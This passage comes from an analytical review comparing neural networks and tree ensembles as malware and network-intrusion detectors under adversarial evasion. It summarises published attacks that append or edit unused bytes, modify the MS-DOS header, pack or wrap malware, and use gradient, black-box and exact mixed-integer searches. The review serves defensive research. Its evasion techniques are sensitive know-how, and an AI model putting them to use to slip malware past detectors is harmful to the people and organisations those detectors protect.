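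Herzog and colleagues did not test attacks that hide malicious features. They accept that such attacks are feasible, but call removing malicious features without breaking the malware an open problem. The 46 working apps suggest that attackers have already solved much of this problem for some features. Max pooling could even make a detector more vulnerable to hiding, because each hidden unit depends on its single strongest feature, and hiding that feature removes everything it contributed beyond the second strongest. Neither study ran DroidBreaker against a monotone detector, so it is unknown how much of MalSets's advantage would remain.

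## Windows programs: networks that read raw bytes against boosted trees

In the Android studies, every detector could use the same list of features. Researchers on Windows malware have mostly compared a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes with a set of boosted trees that uses measurements of the file's structure. These designs differ in both input and learning method, so a gap between them doesn't by itself show which difference matters. The vendors' claim mixes the same two differences.

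### The two standard designs

The network is MalConv, which Edward Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017. It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same learned pattern detectors, called filters, to every part of its input. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (Suciu, Coull and Johns, 2018) describes the steps. MalConv reads up to 2 MB of a program and fills up shorter files with a special padding value. It converts each byte into eight numbers learned in training, then divides the file into at most 4,195 windows of 500 bytes. Each of its 128 filters computes one number for every window, and only the highest number from each filter goes on to the final layers, which compute the score. The score therefore depends on 128 numbers from at most 128 windows, however long the file is.

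The usual classical detector is LightGBM, trained on EMBER. Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth published EMBER in 2018. It contains features from 1.1 million Windows programs, but not the programs, and represents each file as a list of 2,381 numbers. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) divides the features into two categories. Some require parsing the Windows file format, such as header fields and imports (the Windows system functions a program uses). Others don't, such as the frequency of each byte value and simple statistics about readable text.

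Both designs are static, which means that they judge a file without running it.

### Why bytes that never run affect the score

A Windows program file contains many bytes that Windows ignores when it runs the program, including gaps between sections, debugging information, a leftover MS-DOS header, and anything appended after the end of the program. An attacker can change these bytes without breaking the malware. MalConv reads them like any others, because nothing in its input marks which bytes Windows will use. Quiring and colleagues call this difference between what a detector reads and what the computer runs the "semantic gap".

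Suppose one of MalConv's filters responds to patterns common in benign programs, and the final layers lower the score when that filter's response is high. In a malware file, the filter's highest response to any window is 0.8. The attacker appends 500 bytes to which the filter responds with 3. Its highest response is now 3, so the score falls, although the program behaves as before. The window's position doesn't matter, because MalConv keeps each filter's highest response across the file. Suciu and colleagues point out that enough appended windows can displace the malware's own windows in many filters at once. The max-pooled Android network was also vulnerable to a single strong sign of harmlessness.

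The EMBER features have a semantic gap too. Appended text changes the byte counts and the text statistics, which can send a file down a more benign branch in many trees. But it leaves the imports and the list of sections unchanged, so an attacker may have to change more of the file.

### Blind changes

In the broadest early test on Windows, the attacker had almost no information. Fleshman and colleagues trained MalConv and their own simpler detector, an n-gram model of byte sequences, on the same roughly two million files. They compared both with four commercial antivirus products, which the licences did not allow them to name. They excluded products marketed as mainly machine learning, so the four represent conventional antivirus rather than classical machine-learning classifiers.

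The first test started with 1,000 malicious files and applied up to ten random edits, such as renaming a section or appending a few bytes, to each one that a detector caught. None of the edits changes what a program does. Three files evaded the n-gram model and 20 evaded MalConv. The antivirus products let through between 130 and 783 files. More edits would probably not have helped against the learned detectors, because the number of evasions stopped rising after the third edit for the n-gram model and after the fourth for MalConv.

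The next test overwrote the stretch of up to 2,048 bytes that mattered most to the n-gram model. Even when the replacement bytes came from benign files in the training data, only 0.13% of malware files evaded the n-gram model, and MalConv's accuracy hardly changed. Fleshman and colleagues infer that the learned detectors use evidence from throughout the file. This is plausible for the n-gram model, but the test was much easier for MalConv because the search for the important stretch did not use MalConv.

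They then ran every file through a packer, a tool that compresses a program so that it unpacks itself when it starts. Both malware authors and honest developers use packers.

| Share of files classified correctly, % | N-gram | MalConv | AV1 | AV2 | AV3 | AV4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, original | 98.7 | 97.2 | 99.5 | 64.9 | 80.5 | 91.9 |
| Malware, packed | 95.0 | 92.2 | 60.8 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 95.2 |
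| Benign, original | 92.1 | 90.7 | 94.3 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 93.8 |
| Benign, packed | 74.8 | 68.1 | 97.0 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 93.4 |

The two learned detectors still caught most packed malware, but they also flagged a quarter to a third of packed benign files. Part of their apparent robustness therefore comes from treating packing itself as a sign of malware. Fleshman and colleagues attribute this to training data in which most packed files were malicious.

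The last test hid malicious code in 13,560 benign programs by stringing together instructions that the programs already contained. MalConv flagged 18.8% of the modified programs and the n-gram model 15.3%, but they had flagged nearly all of these before the injection. The injection raised the detection rate by only 1.2 percentage points for MalConv and 0.4 for the n-gram model, against 22.1 for the best antivirus product. It does leave traces in the bytes, because a new n-gram model that Fleshman and colleagues trained specifically to recognise injected files was right 97.6% of the time. The original detectors had seen too few examples of such files.

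Fleshman and colleagues present all this as a comparison of machine learning with antivirus products, and machine learning does well in it. Only the n-gram model and MalConv are relevant to comparing deep with classical learning. Both were trained on the same files and read raw bytes, and their false-positive rates were close (7.9% and 9.3%). The n-gram model resisted the random edits slightly better and lost less to packing, while MalConv did marginally better on injected code. These results don't suggest that a deep network on raw bytes is harder to evade than a simple model on raw bytes, at least for an attacker who works blind.

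### Chosen bytes

MalConv is much weaker against an attacker who can compute which bytes to add. The network converts each byte to eight numbers using a lookup table, which was supposed to make gradient attacks difficult. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018), Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues worked around this by computing how the score responds to those numbers, then picking the byte value that best matched the change they wanted. They appended up to 10,000 bytes chosen this way to each of 200 malware files, and 60% evaded the network. Random bytes had little effect.

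The attack lengthened the average file in the sample, which had about 340,000 bytes, by roughly 3%. The abstract's figure of less than 1% is a share of the network's fixed input of a million bytes, most of which is padding for a typical file. Even 3% is a small change, and the network itself is a more serious limitation. Kolosnjaji and colleagues trained it on half of 13,195 files. It caught 84.7% of malware on average, but that share varied by almost 12 percentage points between training runs. The researchers accept that the small dataset may have made evasion easier.

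To test how much the training data matters, Suciu and colleagues attacked three versions of MalConv: one trained on 8,598 files to resemble the earlier experiment, a published one trained on EMBER's 900,000 training files, and one trained on 12.5 million files. Their main attack computes the gradient once and sets all the appended bytes at once. The table shows the share of 400 initially detected malware files that evaded each version.

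| Appended bytes | Trained on 8,598 files | Trained on EMBER | Trained on 12.5 million files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The network with the most training data was by far the easiest to evade, though it was also a much better detector. It classified 89% of files in a large test set correctly, against 73% for the version trained on 8,598 files. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on more data learns longer byte patterns, so a single gradient gives the attacker more information. Copying bytes from the beginning of benign files gave the opposite ranking. At 10,000 bytes, this attack succeeded 9% of the time against the small-data version and only 1% against the version with the most data. Tests on the small-data version alone would therefore have underestimated the gradient attack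 on the better detector and overestimated the copying attack.

The 1% in the table doesn't mean the small-data network is safe, either. Suciu and colleagues expect an attack that recomputed the gradient after every byte to do better. They also tried to repeat the attack by Kolosnjaji and colleagues, and none of their altered files evaded the network. The only deliberate difference was the padding value, which Kolosnjaji and colleagues had set to zero. If a detail like this can reduce the evasion rate from 60% to 0%, we can't infer much from either figure about convolutional networks in general.

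Later attacks needed far fewer bytes. Suciu and colleagues had already found that changing about 1,000 bytes in the gaps inside a file succeeded more often than appending the same number (27% versus roughly 20% on their largest network). In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) tested an attack that edits only part of the 64-byte MS-DOS header, which has no function in a modern program. It evaded MalConv 93% of the time. The attack comes from earlier work by Luca Demetrio and colleagues, who had found that MalConv relied on this header to classify files.

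Two variants that were also allowed to edit the bytes after the header succeeded only 56% and 44% of the time. More freedom can't make evasion harder for an attacker who searches well, so the lower rates must come from the search or from differences in the files that each attack altered. Either way, the success rate depends on more than the detector.

### The 2019 contest

None of these attacks on MalConv tested a tree ensemble under the same conditions, but the first public contest did. In August 2019 the security company Endgame gave entrants 50 working malware files and full access to three detectors trained on the EMBER collection: MalConv, a variant called non-negative MalConv, and a LightGBM tree ensemble. An altered file scored a point for each detector it evaded if it still behaved like the original when the organisers ran it in isolation.

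In *Shallow Security*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2019) got all 50 files past all three detectors, so the final results don't show which detector was harder to evade. But the detectors did differ in the team's earlier attempts, which the paper also describes.

Appending random data affected the original MalConv most and LightGBM least, and the effects were strongest above a megabyte. This fits the smaller experiments, in which adding up to 10,000 random bytes failed. Appending more than 10,000 pieces of text from benign programs strongly affected all three detectors. Appended data alone was usually enough to evade the two networks, but it did not reliably evade LightGBM. Copying header values from benign files got only six samples past all the detectors, so LightGBM evidently relied on more than those values. Ceschin and colleagues eventually placed each malware file inside a new program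 with an ordinary header and ordinary sections, then added benign data to that program.

When an attack evaded LightGBM, the model labeled the malicious file benign with high confidence. For one remote-control program, its output changed from 100% confidence that the file was malicious to 99.97% confidence that it was benign.

MalConv also wrongly flagged 71% of the programs in a fresh Windows installation as malware, and non-negative MalConv flagged 88%. LightGBM flagged none. The two networks were still easier to evade than LightGBM, although flagging so many programs should have made evasion harder. At a threshold with a false-positive rate that customers could tolerate, they would have missed even more malware.

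Appended data often defeated Non-negative MalConv, even though its weights cannot be negative and a similar constraint protected the monotone Android detectors against every added feature. Ceschin and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that MalConv also reads the padding after a short file, so appended bytes replace part of its input rather than only adding to it. Wrapping the malware in a new program is even further from a pure addition, because it can shift the malware's bytes across the boundaries of the 500-byte windows and so change the input to every filter.

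LightGBM was also biased, in its case towards flagging packed files. When Ceschin and colleagues packed a set of ordinary malware samples, the share that LightGBM flagged rose from 67% to 88%, while MalConv's share rose only from 65% to 67%. LightGBM also flagged benign software after they packed it, because it had partly learned to detect the packer.

### The 2020 contest

In 2020, Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI took over the contest and invited entrants to submit their own detectors. A submission had to catch at least 90% of malware, flag at most 1% of benign files and answer within five seconds. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* reports about 60 registrations but only two valid detectors, which joined a LightGBM model that the organisers supplied. Attackers again received 50 malware files, but this time they saw only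 the detectors' verdicts.

Both submissions relied on decision trees. One, by the Brazilian team that had beaten the 2019 detectors, was a random forest that worked mostly on header fields and imports. The other was PEberus, by Quiring and colleagues. Because no neural network competed, the contest can't show which kind of detector is harder to evade, but it does show how much careful design can improve a classical detector and the limits of that improvement.

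PEberus combines several components and labels a file malicious if any one of them does. Four sets of boosted trees use EMBER features without the header fields, which Quiring and colleagues had found too easy to forge. Another set of trees is monotone, so added byte patterns cannot lower its score. PEberus also uses hand-written signatures for known malware and simple checks for filled gaps, duplicate sections and unusually large attachments at the end of a file. Finally, a record of earlier malicious submissions helps it catch attackers who keep sending slightly different versions of the same file.

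Of the working files that evaded at least one of the three detectors, 94% evaded the organisers' LightGBM model, 58% the random forest and 23% PEberus. These shares are not attack success rates as defined earlier, and they are higher than they would be if they included attempts that failed against all three detectors. The order is still informative, since all three were tested on the same files.

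An attack that used an automatic search to add benign content to the end of a file or in a new section never evaded PEberus. Adding a made-up digital signature worked for 18% of files. The winning team got all 50 files past PEberus by wrapping the malware in another program and encoding it so that its original bytes no longer appeared in the file. None of PEberus's parts, including the monotone trees, could detect the malware, because the file no longer contained the malicious patterns to count. MalConv would not have found those patterns either, so this failure has more to do with static analysis than with trees.

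*No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) is the winners' account of their attack. They used 741 queries for 150 successful evasions, or about five each. They had unusual advantages, since they had built the random forest, one of the targets, and had attacked a model much like another target the year before. In a small check by CUJO AI on the first ten files, the average share of commercial antivirus engines that raised an alarm fell from 79% for the originals to 62% for the winning versions.

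Before the contest, the random forest caught 89% of 594 altered files from 2019 that had beaten MalConv and LightGBM. That test overstated its robustness, because none of the files had been made to evade it. When its own developers attacked it, all 50 files got through. Retraining it on the 2019 files allowed it to catch the new ones, but it then also flagged 78.5% of benign Windows programs.

During the last five days of the contest, an error caused the organisers' system to accept every altered file as working, even if it crashed. CUJO AI initially thought another entrant had won and had to change the ranking after the error was discovered.

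### Comparisons from 2025

Kozák and Jureček compared boosted trees and MalConv more directly by attacking both with the same tool, MAB-Malware. It tries harmless edits, learns which ones work, and then removes the unnecessary ones. It evaded boosted trees on EMBER features 74.8% of the time and MalConv 91.0% of the time, with more than 5,000 altered files for each. As in the 2019 contest, both detectors failed badly, and the network on raw bytes failed more often.

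The ranking doesn't always hold, though. Kozák and Jureček also cite an earlier study by their group in which another self-learning attack, with similar edits, evaded the boosted trees 68.6% of the time and MalConv only 13.3%. Given the 93% for edits to the MS-DOS header, the 13.3% looks like a failure of that particular attack rather than evidence that MalConv is hard to evade. The study is recent, but its two targets date from 2017 and 2018, so it doesn't show how a current commercial detector would do.

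A newer deep-learning approach uses graphs instead of raw bytes. Software takes the program apart and maps which functions call which, and the possible paths through each function. A graph neural network then learns from the resulting graphs. In *A Unified Comparison of Tabular and Graph-Based Feature Representations in Machine Learning* (2025), Bettaieb, Lucca and colleagues compared such a network, MalGraph, with LightGBM on EMBER features. They trained both on the same 9,508 programs, half of them malicious, and tested them on later malware from the same collection and on programs from other sources.

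| Result, % | Boosted trees on EMBER features | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same sources as the training files | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Accuracy, other sources | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| Balanced accuracy after packing | 94.7 | 52.8 |
| Attack success rate, same sources | 99.1 | 0.0 |
| Attack success rate, other sources | 98.4 | 1.4 |

In the last two rows, Bettaieb and colleagues aimed the attack, again MAB-Malware with its default settings, only at the trees, then tested the graph network on the resulting files. The rows therefore do not show that deep learning is harder to evade. Most of the edits do not touch the program's functions, so the graphs that the network reads stayed the same. The six files that did evade it had gained a section with benign functions, which changed the graph. This suggests that an attacker who set out to change the graph could have some success, and researchers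 have published attacks on related graphs. Bettaieb and colleagues themselves describe the relative robustness of the graph network as uncertain.

Packing gives a fairer comparison because it was not designed to evade either detector. The graph network caught all the packed malware, but its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of malicious and benign files classified correctly) was 52.8%, so it classified only about 6% of the packed benign programs correctly. It was reacting to the packer, which replaces a program's visible structure with that of a small unpacking routine. The trees performed much better, even though packing changed nearly all the features they used.

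Bettaieb and colleagues repeated the comparison using records of what each program did in a two-minute test run. Packing again hurt the graph network more than the trees, with balanced accuracy of 73.2% against 92.7%. They didn't attack these two detectors.

MAB-Malware's success rate against boosted trees was 99.1% in this study and 74.8% in the one by Kozák and Jureček, although both used the same type of model and the same features. One likely reason is training data, since Kozák and Jureček attacked the tool's ready-made EMBER model while Bettaieb and colleagues trained their own on a far smaller collection. The 24-point gap between two versions of the same detector is larger than the 16-point gap between the trees and MalConv.

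### Input or learning method

Most of these results don't show whether the input or the learning method made the difference, because the trees always used measurements of the file, MalConv always used raw bytes, and the graph network always used graphs. A few comparisons hold either the input or the learning method roughly constant.

Fleshman and colleagues kept the input nearly the same by giving raw bytes to both a simple n-gram model and a deep network, MalConv. The two behaved almost alike. However, the attacker was blind, and none of these studies computed the best bytes to add against the n-gram model, so it could be as weak as MalConv or weaker.

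All three detectors in the 2020 contest relied on trees, so the learning method was roughly constant. Ceschin and colleagues first tried appending benign text and random bytes to the 50 malware files against each detector. This got 36 files past the organisers' LightGBM model, eight past the random forest and none past PEberus. The organisers' model used the full EMBER features, including the byte counts and text statistics that appended data changes. The random forest used far fewer of these. PEberus used many of them in some of its parts, but its other parts and its separate checks covered the weakness. Much of the large difference in robustness therefore came from the detectors' features and checks.

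Which detector is easier to evade also depends on the type of edit. Fleshman and colleagues note that small edits to headers and sections, which had evaded a detector built on header features in earlier work, did almost nothing to detectors that read bytes. In the 2019 contest, appending large amounts of data defeated the byte-reading detectors more easily than the trees. Each detector is vulnerable to changes in whatever it measures. This undermines the World Economic Forum article's argument that a network is harder to fool because it takes in all the raw bytes. Those bytes include ones that an attacker can change without breaking the program, and changing a few dozen in the MS-DOS header can be enough to evade detection.

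The evidence lacks an experiment that attacks a neural network trained on the EMBER features and LightGBM equally hard, on the same files and at the same false-positive rate. The closest substitute is the Android benchmark by Herzog and colleagues.

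## Network traffic: tree ensembles against neural networks

Studies of network traffic allow a direct comparison that the Windows studies don't, because the tree ensembles and neural networks usually take the same measurements as input. Monitoring software groups packets into flows, each of which is one exchange between two computers. It then gives the detector a row of measurements for each flow, such as its duration and the number of packets sent in each direction.

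In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) attacked tree ensembles and neural networks on the same flows and at the same false-positive rate. The tree ensembles were harder to evade, and far harder under the largest changes. Other recent studies of network traffic found the opposite.

### Four detectors on the same flows

Zaro trained a random forest, XGBoost and two small neural networks on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset of benign and attack traffic. The networks are a convolutional network (1D-CNN) and an FT-Transformer, which learns which features to combine, as a language model does with words. Zaro used a release that corrects known labeling errors in the original dataset, and removed duplicate flows. Zaro also removed addresses, port numbers and timestamps, which identify a flow without describing its behavior, leaving 82 features.

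Each detector's threshold was the score that 1% of benign validation flows exceeded. Zaro ran the experiment five times with different random samples. Before any attack, all four detectors caught at least 99.9% of the attack flows, so the attack success rate is almost exactly 100% minus the detection rate after the attack.

The attacker may alter 42 of the features. These mostly describe what the attacker's own machine sends and when, such as packet sizes and the gaps between packets. The other 40 stay fixed, because they depend on the victim's replies or on how the network protocol works.

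A budget, ε, limits how far each feature may move. Traffic measurements vary widely, so Zaro takes the logarithm of each feature and divides it by σ, the standard deviation of the logged values. If *x* is the original value, a move of ε multiplies or divides 1 + |*x*| by e^(εσ). The table gives the median factor across the 42 features and, as an example, how far that factor would let a count of 99 packets move.

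| Budget | Median factor | Range for a count of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.18 | 84 to 117 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 52 to 189 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 19 to 499 |

Zaro considers budgets up to 0.2 plausible for an attacker who controls their sending rate and packet sizes. The 0.5 budget is a stress test.

The detectors were then tested against five attacks. The first, a control, changed features at random. The second altered flows using gradients from a surrogate network, then applied them to all four detectors. A white-box attack used the gradients of the two neural detectors. A black-box attack used only the detectors' scores. It moved one feature at a time up or down by the full budget and kept any change that lowered the score. The last attack, a search designed for trees, tried values on either side of the trees' thresholds.

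| Detection after the attack, % | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes, budget 0.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Repeated gradient steps on a surrogate, budget 0.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 75.8 | 97.4 |
| White-box gradient, budget 0.2 | – | – | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| White-box gradient, budget 0.5 | – | – | 22.0 | 82.4 |
| Black-box search, budget 0.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
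| Black-box search, budget 0.5 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 18.7 | 66.7 |
| Tree search, budget 0.2 | 99.7 | 99.7 | – | – |
| Tree search, budget 0.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | – | – |

At the budget that Zaro calls realistic, all four detectors still catch more than 90% of the attack flows, but the networks are easier to evade. The black-box search succeeds about 9% of the time against the 1D-CNN and 5% against the transformer, compared with 0.2% against either tree ensemble. The gap becomes very large only at a budget of 0.5, and its size varies between training runs. The 1D-CNN's detection rate ranges from 7.1% to 31.5% across those runs, and even the highest rate is far below that of the trees.

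The black-box search was more effective against the networks than the white-box attack, even though the white-box attack uses more information about them. The comparison isn't exact because the two used different samples of flows, with rarer types of attack traffic making up a larger share of the black-box sample. Still, it suggests that an attack stronger than the white-box attack's ten gradient steps is possible, and that the networks may be easier to evade than the table shows.

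### Attacking trees without gradients

A tree ensemble may also appear robust only because the attack searched poorly for inputs that evade it, since the ensemble has no gradient for the attack to follow.

Trees are easier to search because a tree's output can change only when a feature crosses one of its thresholds, so an attacker needs to try only one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. For each feature, Zaro's tree search takes up to 24 of the thresholds within the budget and tries a value just below and just above each, along with both ends of the permitted range. It keeps the best value and moves on to the next feature, going through the whole list three times.

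Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, built a faster search on the same fact. At each step, it finds the single feature whose change helps the attacker most. It walks down each tree once and records which leaves (endpoints) the sample could reach by changing only one feature, which avoids scoring the whole ensemble again for every candidate value.

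Both searches can get stuck, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a detector reads two features of a flow, its sending rate *r* and its packet size *s*, both on a common scale. It adds up the outputs of two trees and flags any flow with a total above zero:

- Tree 1 gives 1 if *r* is at least 4. If *r* is below 4, it gives 2 when *s* is at least 5, and −1 when *s* is below 5.
- Tree 2 gives 1 if *s* is at least 5. If *s* is below 5, it gives 2 when *r* is at least 3, and −1 when *r* is below 3.

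The attacker's flow has *r* = 5 and *s* = 6, so each tree gives 1 and the total is 2. Lowering *r* alone makes tree 1 give 2, and lowering *s* alone makes tree 2 give 2, so either change raises the total to 3. A search that changes one feature at a time and keeps only improvements stops immediately, and the detector looks robust.

Kantchelian and colleagues avoid this by writing the whole problem as a mixed-integer program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then finds the smallest change that works, or proves that there isn't one. In the example, let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if the altered flow has *r* < 4, *r* < 3 and *s* < 5 respectively, and 0 otherwise. Let *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ stand for the leaves of tree 1 with outputs 1, 2 and −1, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ for the leaves of tree 2 with the same outputs. A leaf variable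 is 1 if the flow ends there and 0 otherwise. The conditions are:

- *b* ≤ *a*, because any number below 3 is also below 4.
- *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ = 1 and *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃ = 1, because a flow ends in exactly one leaf of each tree.
- *t*₁ = 1 − *a*, *t*₂ ≤ 1 − *c* and *t*₃ ≤ *c*, which tie the leaves of tree 1 to the answers that lead there.
- *u*₁ = 1 − *c*, *u*₂ ≤ 1 − *b* and *u*₃ ≤ *b*, which do the same for tree 2.
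- *t*₁ + 2*t*₂ − *t*₃ + *u*₁ + 2*u*₂ − *u*₃ ≤ 0, because the detector must label the flow benign.

There are nine ways to pick one leaf from each tree, and only three have a total of zero or less. Two of these are impossible. *t*₁ and *u*₃ total 0 but require *r* to be both at least 4 and below 3, while *t*₃ and *u*₁ total 0 but require *s* to be both below 5 and at least 5. The remaining pair, *t*₃ and *u*₃, totals −2 and requires *r* < 3 and *s* < 5.

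The smallest change that evades the detector therefore lowers *r* from 5 to just under 3 and *s* from 6 to just under 5. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 2.5 can do this. If the limit is 2 or less, *r* cannot get below 3 and the program has no solution, which proves that no attack within that limit can get this flow past the detector.

Real ensembles have far too many combinations to list. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an input with a given label is NP-complete for tree ensembles, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, solvers often still finish in a reasonable time. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) extended the method to look for places where a small increase in one feature makes the output jump and then jump back. For most of the models they tried, with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8, the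 search finished within about an hour and a half. They found such jumps in almost every model they examined.

### What exact search found

Zaro ran the exact search on both tree ensembles, with up to 200 flows per attack family in each of the five runs. At a budget of 0.5, the solver proved that at least 98.8% of flows could not evade the random forest through any permitted change, and that at least 99.3% could not evade XGBoost. At a budget of 0.2, the figures were 99.8% and 100.0%. Across all runs, the solver found 55 working evasions and left 49 flows undecided.

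All but one of these four percentages, the random forest's at 0.5, are higher than the matching detection rates under the tree search, by up to 0.3 points. A proven minimum shouldn't exceed the detection rate under a search if both methods were tested on the same flows under the same limits, so the two tests must have differed somewhere. The discrepancy is much too small to change the ranking.

The networks were tested only with attacks that might have missed some evasions, not with an exact search. A better attack could lower their scores further, but it could hardly lower the trees' scores at these budgets. The trees' advantage is therefore well supported within Zaro's limits on the attacker.

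The result is still surprising, because Kantchelian and colleagues had found trees to be the most fragile of the models they tested. They compared boosted trees and a random forest with linear models, a support vector machine, a neural network with three hidden layers, and a model that combines many linear classifiers. The models had to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in 784-pixel images. For 100 images that every model classified correctly, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would alter each model's answer.

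The tree ensembles were among the most accurate models, but they were the easiest to evade by all four measures of the size of a change: the number of pixels altered, the sum of the alterations, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the largest alteration to any one pixel. The support vector machine, which used a curved boundary, seemed hardest to evade.

The comparison with the neural network is a little unfair to the trees. Kantchelian and colleagues computed the smallest change needed for evasion exactly for the trees and the linear models, but had to use approximate attacks on the neural network and the support vector machine. An approximate attack may miss the smallest change and so make a model look harder to evade than it is. But the trees were also easier to evade than the linear models, and the smallest change was computed exactly for both.

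This result also complicates Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave almost linearly. Boosted trees are highly nonlinear, yet they were even easier to fool in this test.

### Why the trees held on network flows

Tree ensembles can thus be extremely fragile on images and extremely robust on network flows, because their design alone does not determine their robustness. A tree is fragile if its thresholds lie close to the data on features that the attacker can change, and robust otherwise.

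Zaro suspects that the trees rely heavily on features the attacker can't control, such as the victim's replies and the flags that packets carry to open or close a connection. On the digits, the attacker could change every pixel. Zaro did not check this, and the exact search can't settle it because it can prove that no evasion exists but can't explain why. If the guess is right, the trees' advantage would shrink against an attacker who could influence the victim's replies, for instance by choosing requests that produce longer answers.

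The Android results fit this account, since white-box attackers there evaded the ordinary tree ensembles every time by adding features from benign apps.

Zaro's attacks also took place entirely in feature space. Zaro checked eight arithmetic rules, and on average 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke each one. For example, bytes per second no longer equalled total bytes divided by duration. Zaro therefore repeated most of the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after each step. At a budget of 0.5, the black-box search left detection at 99.7% for the random forest, 99.4% for XGBoost, 20.7% for the 1D-CNN and 65.6% for the transformer, so the broken arithmetic hadn't caused the gap between the tree ensembles and the neural networks. Even with consistent features, a flow may be impossible to produce with any real sequence of packets.

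The random split is a further weakness, because nearly identical flows from one attack session can end up in both the training and the test data. When Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, the lowest detection rate at budgets up to 0.2 was 98.5% for the random forest, 98.2% for XGBoost and 80.3% for the 1D-CNN. This more realistic split widened the gap between the tree ensembles and the 1D-CNN. This test did not include the transformer.

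A second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, gave the same order at those budgets, with 99.8% and 99.1% for the trees and 96.3% for the network, a difference of only about three points. Both networks in the study were small and trained for only ten passes through the data, and Zaro tried no defences. A larger network might do better, but nobody has shown this on these flows.

### Attacks that the detector has never seen

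Vendors often promise protection against both unknown and evasive attacks, as Deep Instinct did in 2015. Zaro's main purpose was to test whether protection against one implies protection against the other. In a separate experiment, Zaro removed a whole family of attacks from the training data, retrained the detectors and measured how much of that family they caught, again at a 1% false-positive rate.

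| Average detection of unseen families, % | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 83.3 | 71.0 | 28.5 | not tested |

All four detectors do far worse against unseen attack families than against altered versions of known attacks. XGBoost was practically impossible to evade with altered attacks, but on the first dataset it misses most of the flows from unseen families, averaged by family. An altered flow stays close to the original attack, whereas a new kind of attack may not resemble anything in the training data.

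The averages hide large differences between attack families. Every detector caught unseen distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target, probably because other flooding attacks remained in the training data. For ordinary denial-of-service attacks, the trees caught about 98% and the networks about 4%. Results also depended heavily on chance. The transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet traffic in one run and none in the other four.

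Detectors trained only on benign traffic missed most unseen attacks, because ordinary traffic also includes many odd but harmless flows. A tree-based detector caught 10.5% of the attacks on average, and a neural one caught 4.6%.

### Studies in which trees did worse

Several other studies from 2026 support the opposite choice of detector. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tests a random forest, a convolutional network and a recurrent network, which reads its input in sequence. It uses about 1.2 million flows from household and office devices, divided into benign traffic and eleven kinds of attack.

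The random forest classified 99.98% of the flows correctly. Raj and colleagues then altered flows to fool the convolutional network, changing each feature by at most 0.01 standard deviations, and tested the forest on them. The forest's accuracy fell to about 27%, while the convolutional network still classified 95.5% correctly. They conclude that the sharp thresholds of trees are easy to cross and that the smoother boundaries of networks offer better protection.

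The features suggest a less general explanation. Raj and colleagues kept the flow's identifier, port numbers and timestamp, all of which Zaro removed. If the recorded attacks took place at different times, a forest can learn to classify traffic largely by its timestamp. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 standard deviations would move a flow by about 14 minutes, perhaps into the period of a different attack. A real attacker couldn't freely make such a change, because the monitoring software records the time and assigns the identifier. Raj and colleagues did not repeat the test without these features, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

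Their accuracy figure also covers twelve classes, so mistaking one attack for another counts as an error even though the detector still raises an alarm. But 27% is almost exactly the share of benign flows in the dataset, which is about what the forest would score if it labeled nearly everything benign. In that case, nearly all the attacks would have evaded detection.

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model adapted to read each flow as a line of text containing feature names and values. The two did equally well on unaltered traffic. Under a medium-strength evasion attack, RoBERTa's F1 score was about 17 points higher than XGBoost's, and both detectors' false-positive rates stayed below 1%.

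This result is harder to dismiss because Atif and Ali removed features that identify machines rather than behavior. But they also removed the server's connection flags and several other features that an attacker could not easily control. If Zaro is right about what made the trees robust, removing those features took away part of XGBoost's protection. Atif and Ali suspect that RoBERTa benefits from seeing the names of the features, which XGBoost doesn't receive. They trained RoBERTa only once on each network's traffic, but XGBoost four times.

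RoBERTa's advantage did not carry over to traffic from a different network. On that traffic, XGBoost's F1 was 15 points higher, and RoBERTa flagged 78% of benign flows in the transfer direction that Atif and Ali highlight. So many false alarms would make a detector almost unusable, however well it resisted evasion.

### Messages inside a car

Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, studied the network that connects the electronic parts of a car. Its messages carry up to eight bytes of data. The detectors read only those bytes, one message at a time. The attacker could change each byte by at most 1 or 5.

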